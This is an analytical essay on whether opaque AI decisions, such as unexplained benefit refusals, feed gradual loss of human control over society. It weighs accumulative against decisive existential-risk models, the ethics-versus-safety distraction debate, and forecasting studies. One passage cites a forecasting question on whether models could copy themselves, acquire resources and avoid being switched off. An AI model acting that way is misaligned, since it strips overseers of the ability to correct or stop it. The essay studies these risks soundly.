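A country that can no longer bring back its human caseworkers would have got there through many small choices, such as not replacing an official who retired. Unexplained decisions might be an early stage of this loss of control and develop into it if nobody intervened. They might instead be a contributing cause, making it more likely without being enough to bring it about. Or the two problems might be separate. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, took roughly this last view in 2023, when he told CNN that his worries about AI were different from those of Timnit Gebru, a researcher known for her work on bias, and that hers were less "existentially serious".

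The answer affects what governments should do. If unexplained refusals are an early stage of losing control over society, giving claimants reasons also protects society as a whole. If the two problems are separate, a government could explain every refusal without reducing the risk of losing control.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues against treating the problems as separate. Kasirzadeh defines an existential risk as the possibility that humanity dies out or declines too far to ever recover. According to the *decisive* hypothesis, AI would cause this through a huge, abrupt event, typically the actions of a superintelligent system with the wrong goals. According to the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a shock that it would once have survived causes a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh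 compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

The decisive hypothesis requires a single AI that can reach nearly everything, from factories to power grids. The accumulative hypothesis requires only ordinary AI systems that each disturb part of society, as long as the disturbances spread and worsen one another. Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario called "the perfect storm MISTER", an acronym for its harms: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and loss of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

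It is 2040, and AI assistants advise people on nearly everything. Forged videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals hijack badly secured household devices and use them together to attack power and communication networks. Governments watch people so closely that many keep their opinions to themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. AI systems also single people out for scrutiny in discriminatory ways, often with little transparency.

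Then a cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down financial markets that AI had already made unstable, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them divided and distrustful, so governments struggle to restore order. Small errors in the AI systems that hospitals and communication networks use become serious under the strain. While every government is busy with its own crisis, regional conflicts grow into wars, and civilisation may never recover.

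Unexplained decisions play almost no part in this scenario. Even if every person an AI system singled out had received an accurate explanation, the attackers could still have cut the power, and the markets would still have crashed. The scenario also ends in collapse, with neither humans nor AI systems steering society, whereas the long-term framing is mostly about a society that keeps working but that people no longer direct. The scenario therefore gives much more support to the idea that present harms could add up to a catastrophe than to the idea that opacity would cause one.

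Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She answers that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread, but weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since world economic output passed its 2019 level again in 2021.

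### Present AI as a risk factor

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe how present AI could make catastrophes with other causes more likely through its effect on what people read, as well as through an arms race between states. Companies train recommendation systems to keep users' attention, and these systems favour posts that make people angry. Voters could become more divided and elect politicians who refuse to compromise, so the legislature fails to prepare for the next pandemic. When it arrives, fewer people would trust official advice on masks and vaccines.

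This route doesn't require opacity either. A platform could publish its ranking formula, and angry posts would still hold people's attention. But unexplained decisions might add to the same loss of trust. If the tax office ruins a mother without giving reasons, she may well ignore the health ministry's request to vaccinate her children. If enough people had similar experiences, unexplained decisions would be a risk factor in Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's sense, even though no AI system had gained any influence.

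*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes gradual loss of control as a chain of events. Capable AI leads to widespread use, which pushes people out of paid work. They then lose their autonomy and eventually cannot afford what they need to survive. The paper presents this as one possible scenario and gives no probabilities. Every step could happen even if AI systems explained their decisions perfectly. An employer might even replace staff sooner if the software could give customers good reasons for its decisions.

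The paper's historical precedent is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and rebounded in less than half an hour, briefly erasing almost $1 trillion. One very large sell order had set off further selling by automated trading programs. The crash took only minutes, although traders had handed their work to such programs over years. The crash shows how systems can together produce a result that none of their owners wanted. It is a much weaker precedent for losing control permanently, because an automatic five-second pause in futures trading was enough to steady that market. Investigators published their explanation of the crash almost five months later.

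### Explanation and correction in four cases

The pause worked before anyone could explain the problem, so people can sometimes correct a system, which here includes withdrawing it, without being able to explain it.

| | People can correct it | People cannot correct it |
|---|---|---|
| **People can explain its decisions** | A published points formula for school places | A benefits system that gives full reasons but that no office can stop using |
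| **Nobody can explain its decisions** | A drug that works for unknown reasons | A benefits system that gives no reasons and that no office can stop using |

The school formula is the easy case. Suppose a city gives 30 points to children with a sibling at the school and 20 to those living within a kilometre. Parents notice that an only child who lives next door can lose a place to a child from across the city, and the council changes the points before the next year.

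Medicine has many examples of things that people can correct without fully explaining them. According to *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)*, the American drug regulator, the FDA, does not require a company to know how a drug works if it is safe and has some benefit. The paper gives the diabetes drug metformin as an example. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* counted 49 drugs with unclear mechanisms among the 583 that the FDA newly approved from 2013 to 2023, or about 8 per cent. Doctors can still take a patient off such a drug, and regulators can ban it. In 1977 the American government took phenformin, a close relative of metformin, off the general market because it could cause a fatal build-up of lactic acid. Officials could do this only because they had a record of the harm and patients had other treatments.

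It is harder to imagine a system that explains everything but that nobody can correct. Suppose one AI system decides every benefit claim in a country. Each letter accurately states the facts and the rule behind the decision, and a claimant whose file contains a wrong figure can have it fixed within a week. Parliament then decides that the rule is too harsh on people with irregular earnings. The tax and housing offices use the same system, and engineers would have to switch it off for six months to change the rule safely. Four million households would receive nothing in the meantime. Doing the work by hand would take 30,000 caseworkers, and the country trains 2,000 a year, so training enough of them would take 15 years. Parliament drops the change, although everyone understands what is wrong with the rule.

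Even when engineers can read a rule, rewriting it can take long enough to change what a legislature does. In March 2020 the US Congress added a flat $600 a week to everyone's unemployment benefit instead of topping up each person's lost wages. It did so largely because many states' old computer systems could not have handled the individual sums, and programmers could not have changed the rules in those systems in time, even though they could read them.

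If the national benefits system also gives no reasons, claimants cannot tell which refusals are mistaken, and parliament may never learn that the rule is too harsh. Adding explanations would help claimants, but parliament still could not withdraw the system without enough trained caseworkers to replace it. If the country had those caseworkers but the system still gave no reasons, parliament could withdraw it as regulators withdraw a drug, but claimants would keep receiving unexplained refusals until then.

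Explanation is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for control. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) holds instead that explainability is necessary for humans to intervene in AI decisions, but regulators intervene in the use of drugs without an explanation of how they work. The narrower claim that a person needs some information about a particular decision to have it changed is more plausible.

### When an explanation still helps

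Information that helps someone contest a decision need not explain it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that a claimant could use information about how uncertain the model was about her, even though it would not tell her why the model refused her. The paper also distinguishes information that is enough to start a review from information that is enough to overturn the decision. An explanation is often enough only to start a review.

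Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, show why. Suppose an explanation reveals that a woman would have been more likely to get a loan if she had asked for a *larger* one. This strange result suggests that the model makes mistakes about people similar to her, but the lender can reply that the model may still be right about her.

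Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that would give the lender good reason, by its own standards, to reverse its decision. None requires anyone to understand how the model works inside. The applicant could show that the lender used a wrong figure and that the correct one changes the decision. She could produce decisive evidence that the model did not use, as a student accused of cheating might produce a video of herself writing the essay. Or she could show that other models, just as accurate and just as well founded, would have approved her application, so the refusal depended on which model the lender happened to choose. She could not easily find this out alone, but a regulator could require the lender to test it.

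Explanations are more useful for repairing a system while keeping it in use. Doctors know that the kidneys remove metformin from the body, so they avoid giving it to patients with severe kidney disease but still prescribe it to others. If they knew only that some patients became ill, they might have to stop prescribing it to anyone. An office that knew its model was misreading irregular earnings could send those claims to a person and keep using the model for the rest.

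Explanations may also help professionals who use AI. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation of a model's output can help doctors understand how the model behaves, make more accurate decisions with it, and justify those decisions. This probably works best for doctors who have examined the patient themselves, because explanations made people accept wrong advice in some experiments.

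### How small losses could add up

The argument that unexplained AI decisions lead to losing control over society has four premises: errors go unnoticed, people lose the skills to do the work themselves, institutions come to depend on AI, and going back to human decision-making eventually becomes impractical. The lack of explanations matters most for the first premise, that errors go unnoticed.

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, explain why people may overlook harm that builds up slowly. No single moment attracts attention, and the harm has several possible causes. For example, a tenant who falls into debt after a wrongful refusal may also have lost her job. Researchers also have to choose what to measure, for how long and compared with whom, and an average can hide a group that is doing badly. Li and colleagues rightly add that these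 difficulties are not evidence that the harm is absent, though they are not evidence that it exists.

The historical cases only partly fit the premise that errors go unnoticed. Tribunals and lawyers noticed the error in Robodebt early, but the government kept using the method. The argument might be stronger if its first premise were that errors go uncorrected, whether or not anyone notices them, but it would then depend less on opacity.

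The evidence that people lose skills is still thin, as the Polish colonoscopy study illustrates. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) makes a related claim about institutions. It argues that governments keep moving their best analysts from long-term planning to the latest crisis, until nobody is left who could question what AI systems recommend. But institutions can maintain skills if they choose to. In 2013 the American aviation regulator encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because it was concerned that pilots relied too heavily on automation.

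Dependence on an AI system can stop people from acting even when they know they should. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply a method that engineers use to analyse accidents in safety-critical industries. They describe managers who see that they should switch off an AI system but do not, because it earns the company's revenue, runs an essential service or has powerful investors behind it. Some have staked their reputations on it and are slow to admit anything is wrong.

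Barrett and colleagues also warn that governments may relax safeguards after a lucky period without accidents. If a serious accident has a 5 per cent chance of happening each year, there is a 60 per cent chance that ten years will pass without one. A minister could then cite those ten years to justify cutting the inspection budget.

The longer an office relies on AI, the harder it can be to return the work to people. Suppose an office has 200 caseworkers when AI takes over most of their work. Each year a tenth of the remaining caseworkers leave, and the manager does not replace them. After ten years, about 70 are left. If each caseworker can train one newcomer a year, and newcomers can then train others, the office could be back to 200 in two years. After 20 years, only 24 are left, and rebuilding would take about four years. Once the last caseworker has left, nobody in the office can train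 newcomers.

In this example, the loss is gradual for decades and then suddenly becomes much harder to reverse, as the argument predicts. But the office could have protected itself cheaply by keeping 24 people who still handled real claims.

Sahoo is much more pessimistic. In his simulation, which assumes that artificial general intelligence already exists, human institutions pass the point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or within 25 to 35 if governments add safeguards such as ways to contest decisions. Sahoo chose the equations, so these figures show what follows from his assumptions and are not a forecast based on data.

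### Whether visible failures bring correction

People who reject the argument reply that failures lead to repairs that make institutions stronger. After the Flash Crash, American regulators introduced trading pauses for individual shares and tightened the rules for halting the whole market. The pandemic caused prices to plunge in March 2020, triggering market-wide halts four times, and trading resumed each time.

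*Why do we need social singularity?* makes a more general version of this objection. It criticises Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, for including only feedback that makes the danger worse and omitting feedback that would slow it. People who lose work or influence tend to organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, with little lasting success, but American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. The criticism is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose diagram of accumulative risk allows for local recoveries and who lists the limits of corrective feedback as an open question. But she assumes the disputed point, that the overall trend is towards greater fragility.

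The dispute depends on whether the share of faults in automated decisions that people fix keeps falling towards zero. If the number of new faults each year stays the same, the backlog grows without limit only in that case. Suppose that 100 new faults appear in a country's automated decisions every year, and that auditors, courts and journalists get half of all outstanding faults fixed by the end of each year. The backlog rises to about 100 and stays there. If they get only a tenth fixed, it levels off at about 900, which is much worse but still stable.

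The view that small losses of control add up therefore depends on people becoming less able to correct them, and on this happening before a failure bad enough to make people rebuild that ability. Evidence that AI systems make many mistakes is not enough to support this view, and neither is evidence of lock-in, the process by which past choices become difficult to reverse. Railway gauges are a standard example of lock-in, but in 1886, after months of preparation, railway companies in the American South moved the rails on more than 11,000 miles of track to a new gauge in about two days, with workers who still knew how to lay track.

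The opposing view depends on failures becoming visible while people still have an alternative to the system. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested in 2016 that people would notice an AI trying to wipe them out and switch it off. He has since become more worried. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) counters this optimism by arguing that people might not recognise a dangerous system before they built it, and might not agree to stop if they did.

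That reply concerns superintelligence and only partly applies to small losses of control. Agreement is easier to reach because a single office can withdraw a bad model without waiting for the rest of the world. But the problem is harder to recognize, since no individual step looks important enough to stop for. An office that loses a tenth of its caseworkers each year attracts far less attention than a trillion dollars vanishing in minutes.

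The optimists' argument also depends on repairs fixing the cause of the failure. Barrett and colleagues cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's warning that investigators often focus on the event that triggered an accident and neglect the slow decline in controls that made it possible. For example, a government could respond to a faulty fraud model by replacing it with another from the same supplier, but its officials would be no better at finding the next failure.

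Opacity makes the pessimists' case more plausible, because errors are harder to fix when people cannot find them, and people may lose trust in the institutions that make them. Unexplained decisions are therefore best seen as a possible contributing cause of losing control over society, rather than strictly an early stage of it. An institution can use an unexplained model for decades and still be able to withdraw it, while another can become unable to work without a model that explains every decision perfectly.

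## Whether attention to one danger comes at the expense of the other

Explaining every decision would not by itself keep society under human control, so governments and funders have to work on both problems or choose between them. Many people who hold the near-term framing believe that governments and funders have favored the long-term problem. Their distraction argument is that warnings about a future catastrophe draw attention, talent, money and lawmaking away from people whom AI harms now.

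The argument became prominent in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Three days later, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, called it "dangerous to distract ourselves" with fantasies of an AI utopia or apocalypse. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but objected that it addressed none of the harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws that make developers disclose their training data and answer for what their products generate. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the quarrel over the letter as a sign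 of a "nascent, identity-based conflict" between two groups.

Critics have made the distraction argument about public attention, research and legislation, and evidence about one of these settles little about the others. A voter can worry about both extinction and fraud scores, but a university has a limited number of research posts. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, Gebru (2022) argued that effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and often gives priority to humanity's long-term survival, was driving the field's research agenda. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made the argument about law in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, where they complained of corporate research reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios".

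People who hold the long-term framing complain in turn that a focus on present harms leaves society unprepared. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, made this complaint about the journal *Nature*, whose editors had urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Price argues that a severe enough harm matters even if it is unlikely. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, and Price suggests that even this rate would be a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk to the whole species.

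That is a good reason to investigate the danger, but it does not settle how much to spend on it or whether the money should come from work on present harms. Price wants one community to work on both. In May 2024, 25 leading AI scientists warned that not enough was being done about the technology's risks, according to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*. But governments can be slow for many reasons, and the warning is not evidence that concern about biased software was one of them.

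### What headlines do to public concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about public attention in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's catastrophic risks, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group read none. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

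Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm. In the later studies they also rated how likely the harm was within ten years and how great its impact would be. If catastrophe headlines distract people from immediate harms, those who read them should rate these harms lower than the control group does. The table gives the difference between the two groups. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.

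| What participants rated | Scale | First result | Repeat in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36* (May) | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42* (May) | +0.11* |

The headlines made people take existential risk more seriously without reliably reducing their concern about immediate harms. The only sign of distraction was a 0.42-point drop in May, which narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in June. The June sample had no Britons, however, so a small effect in Britain remains possible. All groups in June also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

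This is good evidence that worrying about one danger does not simply stop people from worrying about the other. It is weaker evidence about public life, because a participant can rate both dangers highly, while newspapers have limited space and ministers have limited time. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with years of coverage. Hoes was rightly cautious when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

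*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* cites a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that Google searches about AI ethics and related harms grew or held steady as talk of existential risk increased. Those searches might have grown faster if existential risk had not competed for attention. One of the paper's writers works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so he has a stake in the dispute.

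Campaigners may have a practical reason to talk about both dangers. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, and that concern rises when messages mention closer harms such as lost jobs. If they are right, campaigners who mainly fear the long-term danger would have reason to start with the near-term one.

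### Two research communities

The distraction argument is more plausible for research, where money and people are scarce. But the largest studies measure how separately the two groups of researchers work, not whether one has taken resources from the other.

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They used keyword lists and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on AI safety, which they associate with rogue systems and existential risk, or AI ethics, which they associate with present harms and bias. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both. The near-equal totals do not show that the fields are equally well funded, partly because Roytburg and Miller chose to include specialist conferences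 for each field.

They then linked co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection. In the resulting network of 4,564 researchers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same category. If two equally large groups chose partners at random, the figure would be about 50 per cent. However, about half of the 4,564 had work that matched keywords from both lists, so the boundary is less sharp than the percentage alone makes it look.

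Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the fields is fragile because it depends on a few people. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers. But when Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels in the same network, the figure was still 52.9 per cent. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few prolific people who connect researchers regardless of field. Better evidence of a divide is that chains of five links or fewer connect 16.9 per cent of pairs of safety and ethics researchers, compared with 21.5 per cent under random labels.

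Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at what AI ethics and AI safety researchers write about each other's field. They collected 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers and used a language model to score how directly each paper discusses the other field's positions and how far it combines the two fields' concerns. They used the scores to sort the papers into four modes, except for 19 whose full text they could not obtain.

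| Mode | Discusses the other field's positions | Combines both fields' concerns | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Little | Little | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Little | Substantially | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Substantially | Substantially | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Substantially | Little | 32 |

The 95.4 per cent figure is less worrying than it sounds, because a statistician who writes about credit scoring has no particular reason to discuss rogue AI. Outright confrontation was rare in both fields, though ethics papers were more than four times as likely to contain it. The scores are also rough. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh rated a sample themselves, their ratings agreed only moderately with the model's until they reviewed the differences.

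Neither study traced funding. If a foundation moves €4 million a year from research on biased software to research on rogue systems, the distraction argument is true of that foundation. If the €4 million comes instead from a donor who would otherwise have funded asteroid detection, research on bias loses no funding, although it may lose some researchers to the new posts. Two research communities might rarely write papers together in either case. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* points to continued funding for AI ethics organisations, which is evidence against a collapse in funding but doesn't show whether they would otherwise have received more.

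### Which dangers legislators cover

Legislators have written much about present harms. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to rate the documents in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, bills and policies, for their coverage of 24 kinds of risk. The five kinds covered by the most documents included privacy, security, lack of transparency and unreliable performance. The five least-covered kinds included risks from many AI systems interacting, the centralisation of power, and the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort. These are close to the concerns of people who fear gradual disempowerment, so the result supports the complaint about unpreparedness more than the distraction argument. However, the five least-covered kinds also included environmental harm, which is a present danger.

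The ranking is only a rough guide. The fifth most-covered risk was "governance failure", but the model interpreted that category too poorly for the result to be usable, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*. Most of the roughly 1,000 documents are American, and many are proposals. A bill can be rated well for a few clear sentences about a risk even if it never passes. The archive also typically leaves out general laws that happen to affect AI, according to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), so it misses much of the law against discrimination.

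The EU's AI Act covers both concerns in one law. Its rules for high-risk systems apply to software that assesses benefit claims and include a right to an explanation. Separate rules require companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include loss of control under the Act's code of practice. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, while legislators postponed those for high-risk systems. The reasons legislators gave for the delay were administrative and unrelated to fear of a takeover, although a critic could see it as an example of long-term concerns distracting from near-term ones.

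American politicians have also addressed both dangers. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI addressed bias, fraud and job losses, and required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed one on catastrophic risk, partly because he feared it would hold back innovation. He signed a narrower bill on catastrophic risk the following year.

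Economic growth may compete with each danger for politicians' attention more than the two dangers compete with each other. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, leaders at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 preferred to talk about accelerating AI progress, which extremely disappointed many groups that had welcomed the earlier British summit on safety. A government that wants to build AI faster has a reason to resist both audits of benefits software and tests for rogue behaviour.

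### Proposals for joint work

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want more critical bridging, but only of research problems. They do not ask the two communities to merge or adopt the same philosophy. People can cooperate without doing either, as the opposing camps on the speed of AI adoption did when they wrote a joint statement.

One of their five proposals is a shared account of what AI tests can establish. Ethics researchers complain that many benchmarks come without a definition of what they measure. Safety researchers have a similar problem with probes, which are tools that read a model's internal activity. A probe meant to detect whether a sentence is true may only be detecting the word "not". Both fields would benefit from knowing when a good test result justifies using a system.

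Another proposal is to study how safeguards interfere with one another. Methods that make language models less toxic can also bias them against marginalised groups. A benefits office might install a filter that stops its chatbot from responding to abusive messages, then find that it also blocks polite claimants who write in a dialect. A safety researcher who tested the filter only on abusive messages would miss this problem. If an ethics researcher simply had the filter removed, the chatbot would respond to abuse again.

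Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also propose joint technical work on open models, whose weights anyone can download. Safety researchers worry that criminals will misuse these models, while ethics researchers worry that without them a few companies will control access to AI. Another proposal is to combine public oversight with research on the race between developers. Among papers that bridge the two fields, 13 of the 38 from safety discuss oversight with enforceable powers, but only one of the 21 from ethics does, although accountability is one of that field's main subjects.

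The remaining proposal, research on the collective safety of many AI systems, is the most relevant to the two accounts of losing control. Ethics researchers would study the claimant who lost her loan and her tenancy because three systems relied on one another's outputs, while safety researchers would study a thousand hospitals whose systems all fail at once. Both cases require testing systems in combination. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only six papers on this theme among the 163 that engaged with or combined the two fields.

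Roytburg and Miller suggest joint conference tracks and a benchmark that a model passes only if it both resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and treats different groups fairly. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) go further and would count any research that aims to reduce harm from AI as AI safety, judging each project on its merits. A funder could then no longer reject research on bias merely because it fell outside AI safety, but would still have to decide what counts as merit.

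### Disagreements about values

Suppose a government has €10 million to spend. It could hire reviewers to correct 5,000 wrongful benefit refusals, or fund research that reduces the chance of humanity permanently losing control of AI by one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, the research would spare 8,000 people on average. These figures are invented, and real ones would be very hard to establish, but people who accepted them all could still disagree about what to do.

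Some would compare 8,000 with 5,000 and choose the research, perhaps adding that losing control permanently is far worse than losing a benefit. Longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, would also count future generations, which would put the research far ahead. Others would say that a government must first correct the wrongs it has done to its own citizens, whatever the totals. Roytburg and Miller describe the critics' fear as one of "deferred justice", in which fairness for people harmed today always waits until somebody has dealt with a speculative danger.

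Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh deliberately leave such conflicts unresolved, including the one over longtermism, and argue that a healthy field should preserve some of them. Joint research would also not settle whose values an AI system should follow, or whether developers can fairly combine conflicting values into a single target. The dispute over open models is partly factual, since researchers can count how often criminals misuse them, but people who agree on the count could still disagree about how much misuse to accept for the sake of spreading power more widely.

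Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call for a shared vocabulary that would separate factual disputes from conflicts of values, but they do not provide one. Meanwhile, a funder could keep a separate budget for each danger to avoid repeating the argument with every new grant, though someone would still have to decide the size of each budget.

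## What evidence would tell the two accounts apart

A funder deciding how much to spend on each danger would want to know what usually happens after people lose control of something to AI. The two framings do not cover this, because each is about which loss of control matters, and a person can think that both do. Evidence can test them only if they are restated as factual claims that cannot both be true.

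Claim A is that losses of control to AI stay local and institutions repair them. Claim B is that the losses compound until society can no longer change course. Under B, this could happen gradually, through decades of growing reliance on AI, or suddenly, with AI systems taking control within a few years.

Supporters of either framing may accept or reject either claim. A lawyer for refused claimants may hold the near-term framing but reject A because she has seen how rarely offices repair faults. Someone who gives priority to the long-term framing may think B unlikely but too dangerous to ignore. Faults could also stay local but go unrepaired for decades, which would refute A without supporting B. Both claims also need a date, such as 2050. Without one, a believer in B can always reply that the worst has not started yet, and a believer in A can always reply that repairs are coming.

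### When an observation counts as evidence

An observation helps to decide between A and B only if it is more likely under one than under the other. In terms of odds:

odds of B after the observation = odds of B before × (chance of the observation if B is true ÷ chance of it if A is true)

Suppose a minister thinks A and B equally likely, and a newspaper reports that a fraud-detection model has led to 300 wrongful refusals. She would expect such a story in most years whichever claim is true, with a probability of perhaps 95 per cent under A and 97 per cent under B. The story should therefore raise her probability for B only from 50 to 50.5 per cent.

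She then learns that the office knew about the fault for two years and kept using the model. Suppose that offices behave this way in 20 per cent of such cases if A is true and in 40 per cent if B is true. The observation is twice as likely under B, so her odds in favour of B rise from 1:1 to 2:1, which is a probability of 67 per cent. These percentages are invented. People would argue about the real ones, but they could also investigate them.

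Much of the evidence in this dispute fits both accounts. Wrongful refusals and growing use of AI, for example, are likely under either account, so more of them would barely help to decide between the two.

### Forecasters who tried to settle a similar dispute

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute looked for observations that would settle a related disagreement, over whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe how 22 people debated the question for eight weeks. Eleven were sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well and were worried about it. The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the gap between the groups does not show how divided experts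 are in general.

Between the start and the end, the sceptics' median forecast of the chance of catastrophe rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25 to 20 per cent. The discussions contributed little to this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is not a good explanation for the remaining gap.

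That catastrophe was much narrower than B. It meant human extinction, or a collapse that left fewer than a million people or an economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. It would not have included a society of 8 billion well-fed people who could never again change its direction.

Another of the institute's questions is closer to B. The institute asked participants when, if ever, AI would displace humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future". The median answer was 2045 among the concerned participants and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom answered "never". Yet the groups largely agreed about what AI would be able to do. In both groups, the median estimate was about a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at mental work in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields.

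The typical sceptic expected AI to be better than people at most mental work for about 350 years without running the world. Some sceptics thought that many important tasks would still need a person, or that robots would lag behind. The sceptics also gave a median chance of 20.4 per cent that people would develop such AI by 2100 but not use it widely, for instance because they decided together not to, compared with 4 per cent for the concerned group. This difference is close to a disagreement about whether institutions can keep control of very capable systems.

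It still differs from the disagreement between A and B. Some participants did not think displacement would be bad, and a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on LessWrong asked whether displacement would include people who defer to AI advisers that truly represent their interests. For A and B, it matters whether those people could dismiss the advisers, but the question does not cover that.

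### The best question they found

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's forecasts. The organisers collected quick forecasts on 33 of them and developed four questions in more depth. Almost all would have an answer by the end of 2030.

The question expected to reduce disagreement most was whether an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, such as METR, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside a controlled environment. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the question's value with a sceptic who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2 per cent and a concerned participant who put it at 22.9 per cent.

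If the answer was "yes", the sceptic's estimate would move to 0.22 per cent and the concerned participant's to 30.5 per cent, widening the gap between them. If it was "no", the sceptic would stay at about 0.2 per cent and the concerned participant would fall to 19.4 per cent. Between them, they put the chance of a "no" at about 78 per cent, so on average the gap would shrink by roughly 5 per cent, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.7. (The published figure is 21.48 points, apparently because it applies a percentage calculated on a logarithmic scale.) Nearly all of the expected narrowing comes from the concerned participant lowering their estimate if several years pass without bad news.

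Several popular topics were less informative. The median participant in each group would not have changed their forecast on learning that the American economy had grown by 4 per cent a year until 2030, or that the government had required AI systems to be tested before release.

### Why an informative question may not bring people together

Two people can learn a great deal from the answer to a question without disagreeing any less. For each group, Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of how much a participant might learn from the answer to their own best question. Suppose both examples concern the same question, and both forecasters give "yes" a 20 per cent chance.

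| | Now | If the answer is "yes" | If the answer is "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned forecaster's chance of catastrophe | 25% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| Sceptic's chance of catastrophe | 1% | 3.37% | 0.41% |
| Gap in percentage points | 24 | 2.83 | 29.29 |

A "yes" would nearly end the dispute by narrowing the gap to 2.83 points, but there is a four in five chance of a "no", which would widen it to 29.29. The expected gap is 0.2 × 2.83 + 0.8 × 29.29 = 24.0 points, the same as the starting gap.

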